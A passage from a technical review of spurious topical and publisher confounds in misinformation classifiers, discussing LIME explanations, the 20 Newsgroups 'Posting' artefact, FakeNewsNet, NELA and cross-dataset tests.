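LIME also gives somewhat different results each time, because it deletes words at random. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number that their proof requires is enormous. It contains the factor

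d⁹ × e^(10/ν²)

so doubling the number of distinct words in the text multiplies it by 512. At the default width, the exponential alone is more than 10⁶⁹. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a run with 5,000 copies, least of all on a long article.

In practice, the method did much better than the proof guarantees. The coefficients varied widely with only 50 copies but clustered near the predicted values with 5,000, and Mardaoui and Garreau saw no loss of accuracy on a text with a larger vocabulary. They conclude that their bound probably overstates the effect of length. These tests used Yelp reviews and left out the step that limits the number of words shown, so a developer who explains long news articles should still repeat each run with different random seeds and compare the lists.

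Another limitation, which matters more for topical confounds, is that LIME can give coefficients only to words in the text, while a classifier may also rely on a word's absence. In the invented collection, a football article without "shocking" gets a probability of 0.171 because it doesn't contain "vaccine". Deleting words from the article never changes that probability, so every coefficient is zero. Such articles make up 41% of the collection, and LIME's explanations for them wouldn't show that the classifier sorts articles by whether they mention vaccines.

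### Choosing which texts to explain

Since a single explanation can be uninformative, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a small set of texts that together show most of what a classifier relies on. They call it submodular pick. LIME first explains many texts, and the results go into a table W with a row for each text and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's coefficient in text i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an overall importance,

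Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

which is high for words that matter in many texts. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts only once, so a text whose explanation repeats words that the user has already seen adds nothing.

Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally hard, so the software picks the text with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage most, until it has as many as the user is willing to read. The coverage function is submodular, meaning a text never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set within it. For such functions, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. By default, the LIME package explains a random sample of 1,000 texts and returns five.

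In the invented collection, "vaccine" has an importance of about 17.2 and "shocking" about 5.8. Submodular pick would start with a vaccine article that contains "shocking". That article covers both words, so no other article could add coverage. A reader who chose one article at random would have a 41% chance of getting an empty explanation.

The coverage formula checks only whether a word has a coefficient above zero in a chosen text, not how large the coefficient is. A text in which "vaccine" barely affects the prediction therefore counts as covering the word just as well as one in which it determines the prediction. Names that affect the predictions for only a few articles have low importance, so the method may leave them out when the user asks for only five texts. A developer probably needs to read more than five to find a confound that consists of many rare names.

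### Atheism, Christianity and "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to distinguish posts in the atheism and Christianity groups of 20 Newsgroups, using single words as features. 20 Newsgroups is a collection of about 18,000 messages sent to 20 online discussion groups in the 1990s. Researchers have long used it as a benchmark for classifying text by topic. The classifier's radial basis function kernel compares whole texts with each other, so it has no separate weight for each word. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly.

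They then ran LIME on individual posts. One explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most influential words for atheism, though none is related to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

The word comes from the header at the top of a message. A sample message in scikit-learn's example includes the line "NNTP-Posting-Host", followed by the name of the computer that sent it. Software that splits text at punctuation turns this label into three words, which tend to occur together, like "vaccine" and "dose". *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, shows two of these words sharing weight in another classifier, a random forest that reached 92.4% on the same two newsgroups. The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the LIME explanation gave "Host" a coefficient of 0.14 and "NNTP" a coefficient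 of 0.12. According to the blog post, removing both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, which is the result of subtracting both coefficients from 0.57.

According to the same post, the test score did not reveal the classifier's shortcut because the shortcut worked as well in testing as in training. "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test posts too, and only two of those were from the Christianity group. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* warns that many classifiers get very high scores on this collection but would not do as well on documents from another period.

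Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of frequent posters. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the name "Keith" appears in 12% of the atheism posts and that nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group. scikit-learn's example traces "caltech" to the same person, Keith Allan Schneider, who wrote from an address at the California Institute of Technology. When other people quoted him, their software copied his name and address into their replies, so a classifier can also use Keith's name to identify posts by people arguing with him.

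With headers, signatures and quoted text removed from the posts, scikit-learn's linear model no longer had "keith" or "caltech" among its top five words for atheism. The top five were now "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". Only "religion" is clearly about the subject, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, the filter that removes this text is far from perfect.

To measure how much the shortcuts had inflated the score, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They compared the original classifier with a version trained after they had manually removed many of the headers and names from the posts.

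| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on religious websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Because the two kinds of web page are equally common, guessing would be 50% accurate. The original classifier scored only about seven points higher, despite its 94% on the newsgroup test. Cleaning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the test posts but raised it by 11.7 points on the websites, so a developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the worse classifier.

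Accuracy on the websites depends on more than header artefacts, because web pages also differ from discussion posts in length, tone and vocabulary. Even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points when tested on web pages instead of posts. Some of that drop may come from artefacts that the cleaning missed and some from the change of genre. The comparison between the two classifiers is more reliable, since the change of genre was the same for both and they differed only in their training posts.

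### What readers did with the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues next tested whether people without training in machine learning could identify the better classifier. They recruited workers with a basic knowledge of religion on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw explanations from the original and cleaned classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing posts had 100 workers.

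According to the interview, 89% of workers chose correctly. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and going by test accuracy would always have been wrong. Workers did considerably better with posts chosen by submodular pick than with random ones. They also did better with LIME than with the rival method, which deletes influential words until the prediction changes, but they did well with that method too. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing people influential words by any method, and LIME's way of finding them added to it.

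Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work by Groce and colleagues, whose participants examined many errors on the 20 Newsgroups data without noticing the data's serious problems. In a smaller test with images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations of its predictions, and 3 trusted it afterward.

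In a second experiment on the newsgroup posts, the researchers asked workers to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten explanations of up to ten words and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and trained a new classifier for each worker. Five more workers then reviewed each of these ten classifiers in the same way, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers knew that the researchers would test the classifiers on religious websites.

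Accuracy on the websites rose from 57% to about 72%, according to the interview. That is slightly better than the 69% Ribeiro had achieved by cleaning the data himself with search patterns, before using LIME. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took less than eleven minutes. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when they saw random posts, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. The workers agreed closely on what to remove. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

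That agreement depended on the kind of word involved. The workers had to separate two topics, so words about atheism or Christianity were legitimate evidence, and the faulty words were pieces of message headers and people's names. Anyone who knows a little about religion can tell that "Posting" is irrelevant to it. In a misinformation classifier, the topical words may be the faulty ones, and they look relevant. A worker who sees "vaccine" in the explanation for a false article about vaccines may well find it reasonable and leave it in. The newsgroup case is therefore a precedent for using LIME to expose accidental patterns in a dataset, but it is not an example of a topical confound.

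## Celebrity names in FakeNewsNet and publisher identity in NELA

In April 2021, Zhou and colleagues published a study of three large datasets that researchers were then using to train news classifiers. In one of them, FakeNewsNet, celebrities' names predict the label "unreliable", which is a topical confound. In another, NELA, the publisher's identity predicts the label. An analyst can find the celebrity names by reading a list of heavily weighted words, but such a list shows only a small part of what lets a classifier recognise a publisher.

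### Why celebrity names predicted the label

Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the words in FakeNewsNet headlines alone, and it classified about 78% of the items correctly. BERT, a neural network that processes words in context and was pretrained on a large amount of general text, reached only 81% with both headlines and articles. In the logistic regression, the five words that counted most towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". The five that counted most towards "reliable" were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards".

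*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of political news and one of entertainment news, which holds about 95% of the articles. Shu and colleagues took the false entertainment stories from GossipCop, a website that checked celebrity rumours and scored them from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, because the site's main purpose was to expose false ones. To get enough true stories, Shu and colleagues added articles from the entertainment site E! Online and treated all of them as true. This gave them 5,323 false stories and 16,817 true ones.

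A rumour about a famous couple is more likely to interest a fact-checker than a report on an awards ceremony, so the false stories contain many famous names. E! Online covered television seasons and awards as well as celebrities, and its headlines used a wider range of words. The procedure did not balance mentions of Brad Pitt between the two classes. Three researchers from the 2021 study, writing for Amazon, stressed that the correlation between his name and false stories doesn't make articles about him intrinsically unreliable.

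The search for the original stories probably strengthened the association. GossipCop didn't give explicit links to the stories it checked, so Shu and colleagues looked for them with Google. For the GossipCop headline "Jennifer Aniston, Brad Pitt NOT 'Just Married' Despite Report", their software searched for the names and the quoted phrase, "Jennifer Aniston Brad Pitt Just Married". Articles found this way are very likely to have those names in the headline. Some searches also seem to have returned the wrong article. Zhou and colleagues found one labeled "unreliable" that simply reported celebrities' reactions to a truck attack in New York and reproduced their tweets.

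FakeNewsNet also has a source confound, because all its true entertainment stories came from one publisher, E! Online. The weights for "at" and "the" may reflect that publisher's headline style, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. An analyst who saw "brad" and "the" in the same list would probably investigate only "brad".

The 78% score is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues don't report the mix of labels in this test. About 75% of the articles in FakeNewsNet are labeled real. If the test had the same mix, a program that always answered "reliable" would score 75%, and the small gap between the two models would mainly mean that neither had learned much. Shu and colleagues' results show more clearly how much the words help. Their precision and recall figures imply that about half of the entertainment articles in their test were false, and a logistic regression on the article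 text classified 64.8% correctly. The words therefore predict the label, but less well than 78% suggests.

### Forum habits in r/Fakeddit

The third dataset in the study, r/Fakeddit, contains more than a million posts from 22 themed forums on Reddit. Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) gave every post the label of its forum. For example, posts from "usnews" are labeled true, and posts from the satire forum "theonion" are labeled fake. The average post is about eight words long.

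Zhou and colleagues' bag-of-words logistic regression classified 86.91% of the posts correctly, slightly more than the 86.44% that Nakamura and colleagues had reported for BERT. The top word for true posts was "psbattle", a tag from a forum where people post genuine photographs for others to alter. The next four were "says", "sues", "accused" and "sells", which are typical of news headlines. For fake posts, the top words were "clicks", "colorized", "2018", "2019" and "mrw". In FakeNewsNet, "2018" counted towards "reliable" instead, so which class the word points to depends on the collection.

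The comparison with BERT may be unfair. Nakamura and colleagues wrote that they had deleted "PsBattle" and "colorized" from the posts because these words revealed the forum. Both words are in Zhou and colleagues' list, so the logistic regression probably had clues that BERT lacked. Nakamura and colleagues also used BERT only to turn each post into a fixed list of numbers, without fine-tuning it for the task, although fine-tuning usually improves accuracy. Still, the word list clearly shows a source confound, because some forums have distinctive tags and habits.

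### Familiar and unfamiliar publishers in NELA

For NELA, Zhou and colleagues used articles from 2018 with outlet-level labels. They compared a random split with a source-disjoint split, which tests classifiers on unfamiliar outlets. Half of the articles in each split were labeled reliable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They tested a TF-IDF logistic regression on titles. They also tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on titles alone and on titles with articles. The last column of the table gives the results of another experiment, in which they shuffled the labels among the outlets.

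| Classifier and input | Random split | Source-disjoint split | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

All three classifiers lost more than ten points on outlets absent from their training data. The source-disjoint score is also more useful in practice, because a platform can block known unreliable outlets with a list and needs a classifier mainly for outlets that nobody has rated yet.

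The source-disjoint figures are averages over five ways of dividing the outlets, and the individual results varied widely. RoBERTa with full articles scored over 90% on one division and below 60% on another, so a developer who tried only one could report a very good or very bad result by luck.

Zhou and colleagues also used the classifiers to rate whole outlets, taking the majority verdict on each outlet's articles. The logistic regression correctly rated 79.3% of the unfamiliar outlets, and RoBERTa with full articles correctly rated 85.1%. Both figures are higher than the article scores, but always choosing the more common label would have been right for 69.3% of outlets. RoBERTa did worse on outlets with fewer than 100 articles, which is a problem for rating new outlets, and it still misjudged many with more than 1,000.

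### The experiment with meaningless labels

The drop on unfamiliar outlets suggests that the classifiers had learned to recognise publishers. To test how well they could perform by doing only that, Zhou and colleagues used labels unrelated to reliability.

1. They kept the random split.
2. They shuffled the labels among the outlets. A reliable newspaper could now have the label "unreliable", which then applied to all its articles.
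3. They trained the classifiers on these labels.
4. They tested them on other articles from the same outlets, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the shuffled label.

After the shuffle, traits that unreliable outlets share no longer help to predict the label. A classifier can do much better than 50% only by recognising each outlet from its name, house style or usual subjects, and learning which label goes with it. RoBERTa scored 95.0% with full articles, less than two points below its score with the real labels.

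This proves that memorising publishers is enough for a very high score on a random split, but a classifier trained on the real labels may also learn other things. RoBERTa scored 80.4% on unfamiliar outlets, well above chance, so it had learned something that carries over from one outlet to another.

The logistic regression lost much more from the shuffle, falling from 77.5% to 66.3%, probably because it has only one weight for each word. With the real labels, two conspiracy sites with similar vocabularies usually have the same label, so the same weights work for both. After the shuffle, they may have opposite labels, and no single weight for a shared word can work for both. RoBERTa can combine many clues, so it has less trouble telling the two sites apart.

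Zhou and colleagues then examined what carries over to unfamiliar outlets. For each test outlet, they measured the distance to the nearest training outlet with the same label and to the nearest with the opposite label. The ten outlets that RoBERTa classified best were relatively much closer to a training outlet with the same label than the ten it classified worst, on all four distance measures they tried. They concluded that a new unreliable outlet that doesn't resemble the old ones may be especially hard to classify.

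The conclusion is plausible, but this test gives it limited support. The distances came from RoBERTa's internal representation of the articles, which training had shaped to separate the two labels, so an outlet that RoBERTa classifies correctly would tend to be near others with the same label anyway. Distances computed independently of the classifier, such as from word frequencies, would be stronger evidence.

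### Why word lists miss most publisher clues

A name like "pitt" stands out because one word carries much of the evidence and has an obvious meaning, whereas house style can consist of many small differences. Suppose an outlet uses each of twenty ordinary words 1.2 times as often as other outlets do. Each word then adds ln 1.2, or about 0.18, to a naive Bayes classifier's log-odds that an article came from that outlet. An article that contains each word once gets a total of 3.65, which turns even odds into a probability of 97.5%. Deleting any one word lowers the probability only to 97.0%, so no single word would look suspicious in the weights or in a LIME explanation.

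Some publisher clues do appear in word lists when the classifier has the full text. *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) repeated the comparison of splits on a sample from the 2019 version of NELA. The accuracy of its TF-IDF logistic regression, which used single words and two- and three-word sequences from titles and articles, fell from 83.8% on a random split to 74.5% on a source-disjoint split. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 91.3% to 75.4%, so its lead shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 0.9 when the publishers were unfamiliar.

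The fifty most important features in the logistic regression included several names of news organisations. "Tass" ranked third, "ap" seventh, "natural news" ninth and "breitbart" thirtieth. The top two were "apos", apparently left over from the HTML code for an apostrophe, and "read more", which probably came from links. Such leftovers can identify a website as reliably as its name. Deleting the names would leave them in place, along with small differences in style.

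Explanation software can miss outlet names that rank among a classifier's top features. Bašić and colleagues also ranked the features with SHAP, which, like LIME, estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. When they averaged the contributions over the whole dataset, only one of the outlet names in the logistic regression's top fifty, "tass", was also in SHAP's top fifty, at number 30. They concluded that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

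However, the two rankings disagree partly because the logistic regression's ranking uses each word's weight, while an average contribution also depends on how often the word occurs. "Breitbart" may determine the classification of a few articles and still have a small average contribution over all of them. An analyst looking for publishers' names should therefore check the ranked weights as well.

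The NELA results also show a weakness in Zhou and colleagues' advice to treat a small gap between a bag-of-words model and the strongest available model as a warning. A large gap may only mean that the stronger model is better at memorising publishers. On NELA titles, RoBERTa beat the logistic regression by 7.8 points with the real labels and by 8.1 points with the shuffled labels, from which it could learn nothing about reliability. Developers need the source-disjoint split to rule out memorisation as the cause of the gap.

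### Errors by topic

To see which subjects caused errors on unfamiliar outlets, Zhou and colleagues looked for title words associated with RoBERTa's correct and incorrect predictions. Words about sport were common in the titles of articles it classified correctly, and words about politics were common in the titles of those it got wrong. In their write-up for Amazon, they add entertainment to the easy subjects and world news to the hard ones.

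Zhou and colleagues suggest that people have more incentive to interfere with political news than with sports news. Another possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that few of the unreliable outlets in NELA cover sport. A sports article would then nearly always be labeled "reliable", and recognising the subject would be enough to classify it. Politics would be harder because both kinds of outlet cover it. Counting the labels within each topic would test this. Either way, an average over all topics makes the classifier look better than it is on political news, where errors probably matter most.

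### A year's gap made little difference

News outlets often cover the same events, which could give a classifier another shortcut. On October 1 and 2, 2018, more than 60 outlets in NELA published over 100 articles about the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. A classifier might learn the label of one such article and apply it to the others.

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019. Accuracy did not clearly depend on the time between the training and test articles. They offer two explanations. RoBERTa may not have memorised events, or events may not predict the label, because reliable and unreliable outlets both report them. The second explanation is likely because NELA contains articles from all its outlets over the same period, so neither class covers a separate set of events.

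Other datasets don't have this protection. Thibault and colleagues trained a model only on the time of each post, and it predicted the labels extremely well in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of rumours. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) describes one event whose 80 posts were all labelled "True", 78 of which contained the name of an actor, "paul walker". On a random split, a classifier can score well on these posts by learning that the name means "true". In FakeNewsNet, an actor's name counted towards "fake" instead.

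Later evidence on NELA is less reassuring about whether a classifier keeps working over time. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) trained BERT on articles from 2019. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.787 on other articles from 2019 but 0.613 on articles from 2020. The paper attributes the fall to changes over time or in the mix of outlets, but its design can't separate the two. The 2020 version of NELA has about twice as many outlets, and the share of articles labeled fake rose from 22% to 52%. Zhou and colleagues warned that a major event such as COVID-19 might change their result, so it would be unwise to rely on it for longer gaps.

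### What changed in later versions

The later NELA releases still use outlet-level labels. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) expanded the collection from 194 outlets to 260, *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) raised the number to 519, and the 2022 release has 361. Adding outlets makes the data more varied but doesn't remove the confound, since Bašić and colleagues still found a large drop in performance on unfamiliar publishers with the 2019 release.

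*NELA-GT-2022* describes no standard training and test split, so researchers choose their own. It strongly encourages more demanding tests, including tests across time and events. To protect copyright, the release replaces about 7% of the words in longer articles with a symbol. These words are chosen by their position in the text, so most of the clues to a publisher's identity remain.

Kishi and colleagues still split both FakeNewsNet and the 2019 NELA articles at random for their within-dataset tests. They warn that such scores overestimate performance, and they also test their classifiers on other datasets. About three quarters of the 18,018 articles in their copy of FakeNewsNet were labeled real, and most of the articles were still entertainment news.

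## Political news classifiers moved from one dataset to another

A classifier that relies on confounds specific to one dataset should lose accuracy on a second dataset, even when both cover the same subject. Hoy and Koulouri tested this on political news in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2022), then used LIME to look for the cause.

### Four collections about one election

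The study uses four public datasets that focus on the 2016 US presidential election. ISOT, from the University of Victoria, takes all its true articles from Reuters. Two datasets come from Kaggle, a website for sharing data and running competitions. The fourth is an older, purely political version of FakeNewsNet.

Hoy and Koulouri turned each article into numbers in five ways. Four were word counts, TF-IDF, BERT and Word2Vec, which gives similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. The fifth was a set of 34 linguistic cues, such as average sentence length, the share of pronouns and the number of exclamation marks. They trained six kinds of classifier on each representation, including logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network.

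To measure accuracy within a dataset, they trained on four fifths of it and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every article had been tested. They then ran the classifiers on the other three datasets without changing the vocabulary or the weights. The table gives averages over all 30 combinations of representation and classifier.

| Training dataset | Articles | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other three |
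|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 44,898 | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | about 6,000 | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 20,800 | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet (political) | 422 | 54% | 54% |

Classifiers trained on the three larger datasets lost 43, 34 and 54 percentage points of accuracy when tested on other datasets. (A later paper by the same researchers gives the drop as about 30%, which is too low.) The FakeNewsNet classifiers had almost no accuracy to lose, since they were close to guessing even on their own dataset. TF-IDF with logistic regression reached 98% on ISOT, 95% on the competition data and 91% on Fake or Real, so anyone who tested it only within those datasets would have thought it excellent. No type of classifier transferred clearly better than the others.

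### The words that LIME returned

Hoy and Koulouri trained a TF-IDF logistic regression on each of the three larger datasets. They used LIME to explain each model's predictions for 100 unseen articles from the same dataset, and counted how often each word contributed to a "real" or "fake" prediction. The table shows six of the most frequent words in each resulting list, with their counts.

| Dataset | Towards "real" | Towards "fake" |
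|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Reuters 52, Washington 19, Wednesday 13, Trumps 11, Tuesday 11, minister 11 | trump 32, just 20, image 11, Obama 11, Hillary 9, don 8 |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | president 20, state 19, Obama 13, house 12, told 10, says 10 | 2016 17, Hillary 13, October 13, election 11, Russia 7, FBI 6 |
| Kaggle competition | Clinton 14, Hillary 11, 2016 11, October 8, war 8, share 8 | Mr 26, president 20, Ms 16, twitter 15, follow 11, com 7 |

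The paper gives only these totals and no explanations of individual articles. The ISOT totals roughly describe a rule that an article is probably true if it names Reuters, mentions Washington and dates events by the day of the week, and probably false if it names Trump, Obama or Hillary Clinton and contains the word "image".

"Reuters" is a publisher's name. It contributed to a "real" verdict in 52 of 100 articles, and a random sample of 100 ISOT articles would contain about 48 true ones, so the classifier probably used the name in nearly every true article. "Washington" and the weekdays look like publisher clues too, because news agencies open reports with a place name and name the day of an event. In the competition data, "Breitbart" is also a publisher's name, and "Mr", "Ms" and "York" suggest the New York Times, which uses courtesy titles. "Twitter" and "follow" may come from lines that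 invite readers to follow a reporter.

Politicians' names are topical words, as are "Russia", "FBI", "election" and "Aleppo", which also appears in the competition list. Some words are harder to classify. "Hillary" shows what an article is about, but it is also a mark of informal style, because newspapers usually call her "Clinton". In ISOT, "trump" counted towards "fake" while "Trumps", apparently "Trump's" without its apostrophe, counted towards "real". Both words refer to the same man, so the difference probably comes from how someone wrote or cleaned the text.

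Hoy and Koulouri concluded that the classifiers had learned words specific to each dataset. Their main evidence was that words about Hillary Clinton counted towards "fake" in Fake or Real but towards "real" in the competition data. They recommended removing such words or selecting them more carefully, and called for larger datasets.

The LIME analysis covers only articles from the dataset on which each classifier was trained, so it doesn't directly explain the failures on other datasets. Applying LIME to the misclassified articles from those datasets would have been more informative, but it still wouldn't have revealed one likely cause, the absence of a word. A classifier that has learned to associate "Reuters" with true articles may flag a true article from another publisher because it lacks that word, and LIME gives coefficients only to words that appear in the article.

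Some indirect evidence suggests that this happened. Hoy's doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2024), repeats the experiment with eight algorithms and reports the errors for each class. On average, the classifiers trained on ISOT correctly classified 81% of the false articles in Fake or Real but only 37% of the true ones. On FakeNewsNet, the figures were 83% and 23%. A classifier that uses "Reuters" to identify true articles would make errors like these. Deleting the word from ISOT, retraining and repeating the transfer test would show how much of the drop it causes.

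### A probable mix-up in the labels

Classifiers trained on the competition dataset scored 36% accuracy on other datasets, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes of about equal size. A classifier that is wrong much more than half of the time has learned something relevant to the labels but applies it backwards. Hoy gives the average accuracy for each pair of datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on ISOT | Tested on Fake or Real | Tested on competition data | Tested on FakeNewsNet |
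|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | – | 59% | 43% | 53% |
| Fake or Real | 65% | – | 31% | 56% |
| Competition data | 35% | 30% | – | 47% |
| FakeNewsNet | 61% | 61% | 43% | – |

Accuracy is below 50% for all six pairs that include the competition data and above 50% for the other six. The simplest explanation is that this dataset's labels were reversed in the experiments. That would not affect accuracy within the dataset, because the training and test labels would both be reversed.

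Two other pieces of evidence support this. Hoy and Koulouri count 10,413 true and 10,387 fake articles in the competition data. *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection* (Janicka, Pszona and Wawer, 2019) gives the same counts for the same dataset, but with the labels reversed. The word lists also make more sense if swapped. "Mr" and "Ms" would then count towards "real", and seven of the words that now count towards "real", including "Hillary", "2016", "October" and "FBI", would match the "fake" list from Fake or Real.

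If the labels are reversed, the correct accuracy for each affected pair is 100% minus the reported figure, and the average over all twelve pairs rises from 49% to about 61%. The classifiers would still transfer badly, but better than chance. The contradiction over Clinton would also disappear, and "Breitbart" would become a sign of a true article in this dataset. The competition data would then be only weak evidence that the same topical word can indicate true articles in one dataset and false ones in another, but the LIME lists would still show that the classifiers rely on topics and publishers.

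Correcting the labels also changes the comparison between words and style. On the competition data, the linguistic cues lost much less accuracy than word-based inputs, which Hoy and Koulouri took as a sign of robustness. But accuracy near 50% means the cues carried over very little, while a word-based classifier that scored 30% with reversed labels would really have been right 70% of the time. In the thesis, the cues averaged 52% across datasets and the word-based inputs 47% to 49%, but this small advantage may come entirely from the reversed labels.

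### What a shared subject does and doesn't rule out

All four datasets cover US politics, so a switch to an unrelated subject, such as from elections to celebrity gossip, can't explain the drop. The experiment is therefore more informative than a test across very different subjects, but the datasets still differ in several ways.

- **Publisher.** All of ISOT's true articles come from Reuters, and the other datasets have different sources.
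- **Labelling rule.** ISOT gives articles outlet-level labels, and Janicka and colleagues report that the competition data relies on a browser extension's list of unreliable sites. The FakeNewsNet labels come from fact-checks. The Kaggle page for Fake or Real doesn't explain how its creator collected the articles, though Hoy and Koulouri note that the dataset appears identical to one known as the KDnuggets dataset.
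- **Period.** ISOT covers 2016 and 2017, while the FakeNewsNet articles are from 2016. The Kaggle pages give little information about dates.
- **Topics within politics.** "EU" and "minister" in the ISOT list suggest that Reuters' foreign coverage makes up part of its true class.

Hoy and Koulouri used the LIME lists to argue that the datasets cover the same period, since all the lists contain words about the election. But the lists show which words separate the two labels, not what most of the articles are about. The thesis also charts the most frequent words in each dataset, which is a better check. However, its chart for FakeNewsNet has the same 20 words in the same order as its chart for the competition data, with counts of up to about 80,000. FakeNewsNet's 422 articles could hardly contain any word that often, so the chart is probably a duplicate.

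The results are also evidence against one suggested cause, the small size of the datasets. Classifiers trained on FakeNewsNet's 422 articles scored 61% on Fake or Real, while those trained on ISOT, which is about a hundred times as large, scored 59%. In the invented vaccine example, collecting more articles in the same way left the confound unchanged, and ISOT seems to be a real example of this. The way the builders chose articles probably matters more than the number they collected.

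### Style as an alternative to words

If topical words and publishers' names cause the trouble, one remedy is to give the classifier only measurements of how an article is written. Janicka and colleagues had already tried this in 2019 with 279 features, including parts of speech, readability scores and the share of words in categories such as emotion. They trained four kinds of classifier on four datasets: the competition data, short statements rated by PolitiFact (the LIAR dataset), true stories that paid workers had rewritten as fake ones, and a small set of stories from Facebook.

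Classifiers trained on the competition data scored 96% to 98% on other articles from the same dataset, but 47% to 51% on the rewritten stories and 31% to 40% on the Facebook stories. On LIAR they scored 57% to 63%, no better than a program that always answered "fake", since about 63% of the statements in that test were false.

The researchers also checked whether individual features behaved the same way across datasets. In the competition data, fake articles were harder to read, used fewer past-tense verbs and described fewer concrete actions. None of these patterns appeared in the other three datasets. Janicka and colleagues concluded that style features don't provide a universal detector, although Hoy and Koulouri cite their paper in support of such features. Genre differences may partly explain the failure, since a readability score means something different for a one-sentence claim than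 for an article.

In *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, Hoy and Koulouri (2025) trained classifiers on NELA articles from 2020 and 2021, labelled by outlet, and tested them on web pages shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had rated individually. This is a better test because the Facebook pages are closer to what a platform would want to classify. To keep large publishers from dominating the training data, they took at most 285 articles from each of 168 outlets, which left about 21,000 after they discarded pages that were no longer available. Each Facebook test used 500 true and 500 false pages.

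They compared word-based inputs with five sets of style features and with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model they trained further on NELA. They also counted advertisements, links to other sites, and links to Facebook and Twitter, on the theory that many fake news sites exist to earn money from traffic.

| Input and classifier | Accuracy on NELA | Accuracy on Facebook pages | True Facebook pages flagged as false |
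|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 98% | 68% | 29% |
| TF-IDF, neural network | 99% | 70% | 37% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 100% | 68% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 100% | 71% | 53% |
| 34 style features, random forest | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| 34 style features, gradient boosting | 89% | 73% | 27% |
| Larger style set, gradient boosting | 92% | 70% | 30% |
| Larger style set with advertisements and links | 94% | 75% | 28% |

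The best style-only classifiers scored three points higher than the best TF-IDF classifier on the Facebook pages and six to ten points lower on NELA. A platform would still be better off with the style-only classifiers, because the NELA score comes from a random split, and Zhou and colleagues showed that classifiers can score higher on such splits by memorising publishers.

The gain is less certain than it looks in the table, however, because the table compares the best results from many combinations of feature sets and algorithms. Style features alone and TF-IDF both averaged about 66% on the Facebook pages across all the classifiers tested. Choosing style over words therefore helped only with certain combinations, which the researchers identified by their scores on the Facebook data.

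The same problem affects their highest score on the Facebook data, 76%, which came from a reduced set of 33 features. They kept features that were useful on both NELA and the Facebook pages, then tested the reduced set on the Facebook data again. Testing it on a third dataset would show whether the selection generalizes. The reduced set scored 91% on NELA, three points less than the full set.

Hoy and Koulouri put more emphasis on the balance of errors. Fine-tuned BERT flagged almost half of the true pages as false, while gradient boosting on the 34 style features flagged 27% of true pages and missed 27% of false ones. The difference is real at the usual cut-off, but a developer can change the balance by moving the cut-off. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it would have made the comparison fairer.

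Counting advertisements and links raised the style classifiers' average from about 66% to 68%. But these counts describe a website's layout as much as the individual article, so they can also identify the publisher. The researchers extracted all the text on each page, so even a count of exclamation marks may partly measure the site's menus and promotions. Such features avoid topical words but may still be confounded by source. They transfer to new unreliable sites that look like the ones in the training data, but would fail on a false article in a well-designed newspaper.

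### Whether larger models avoid the problem

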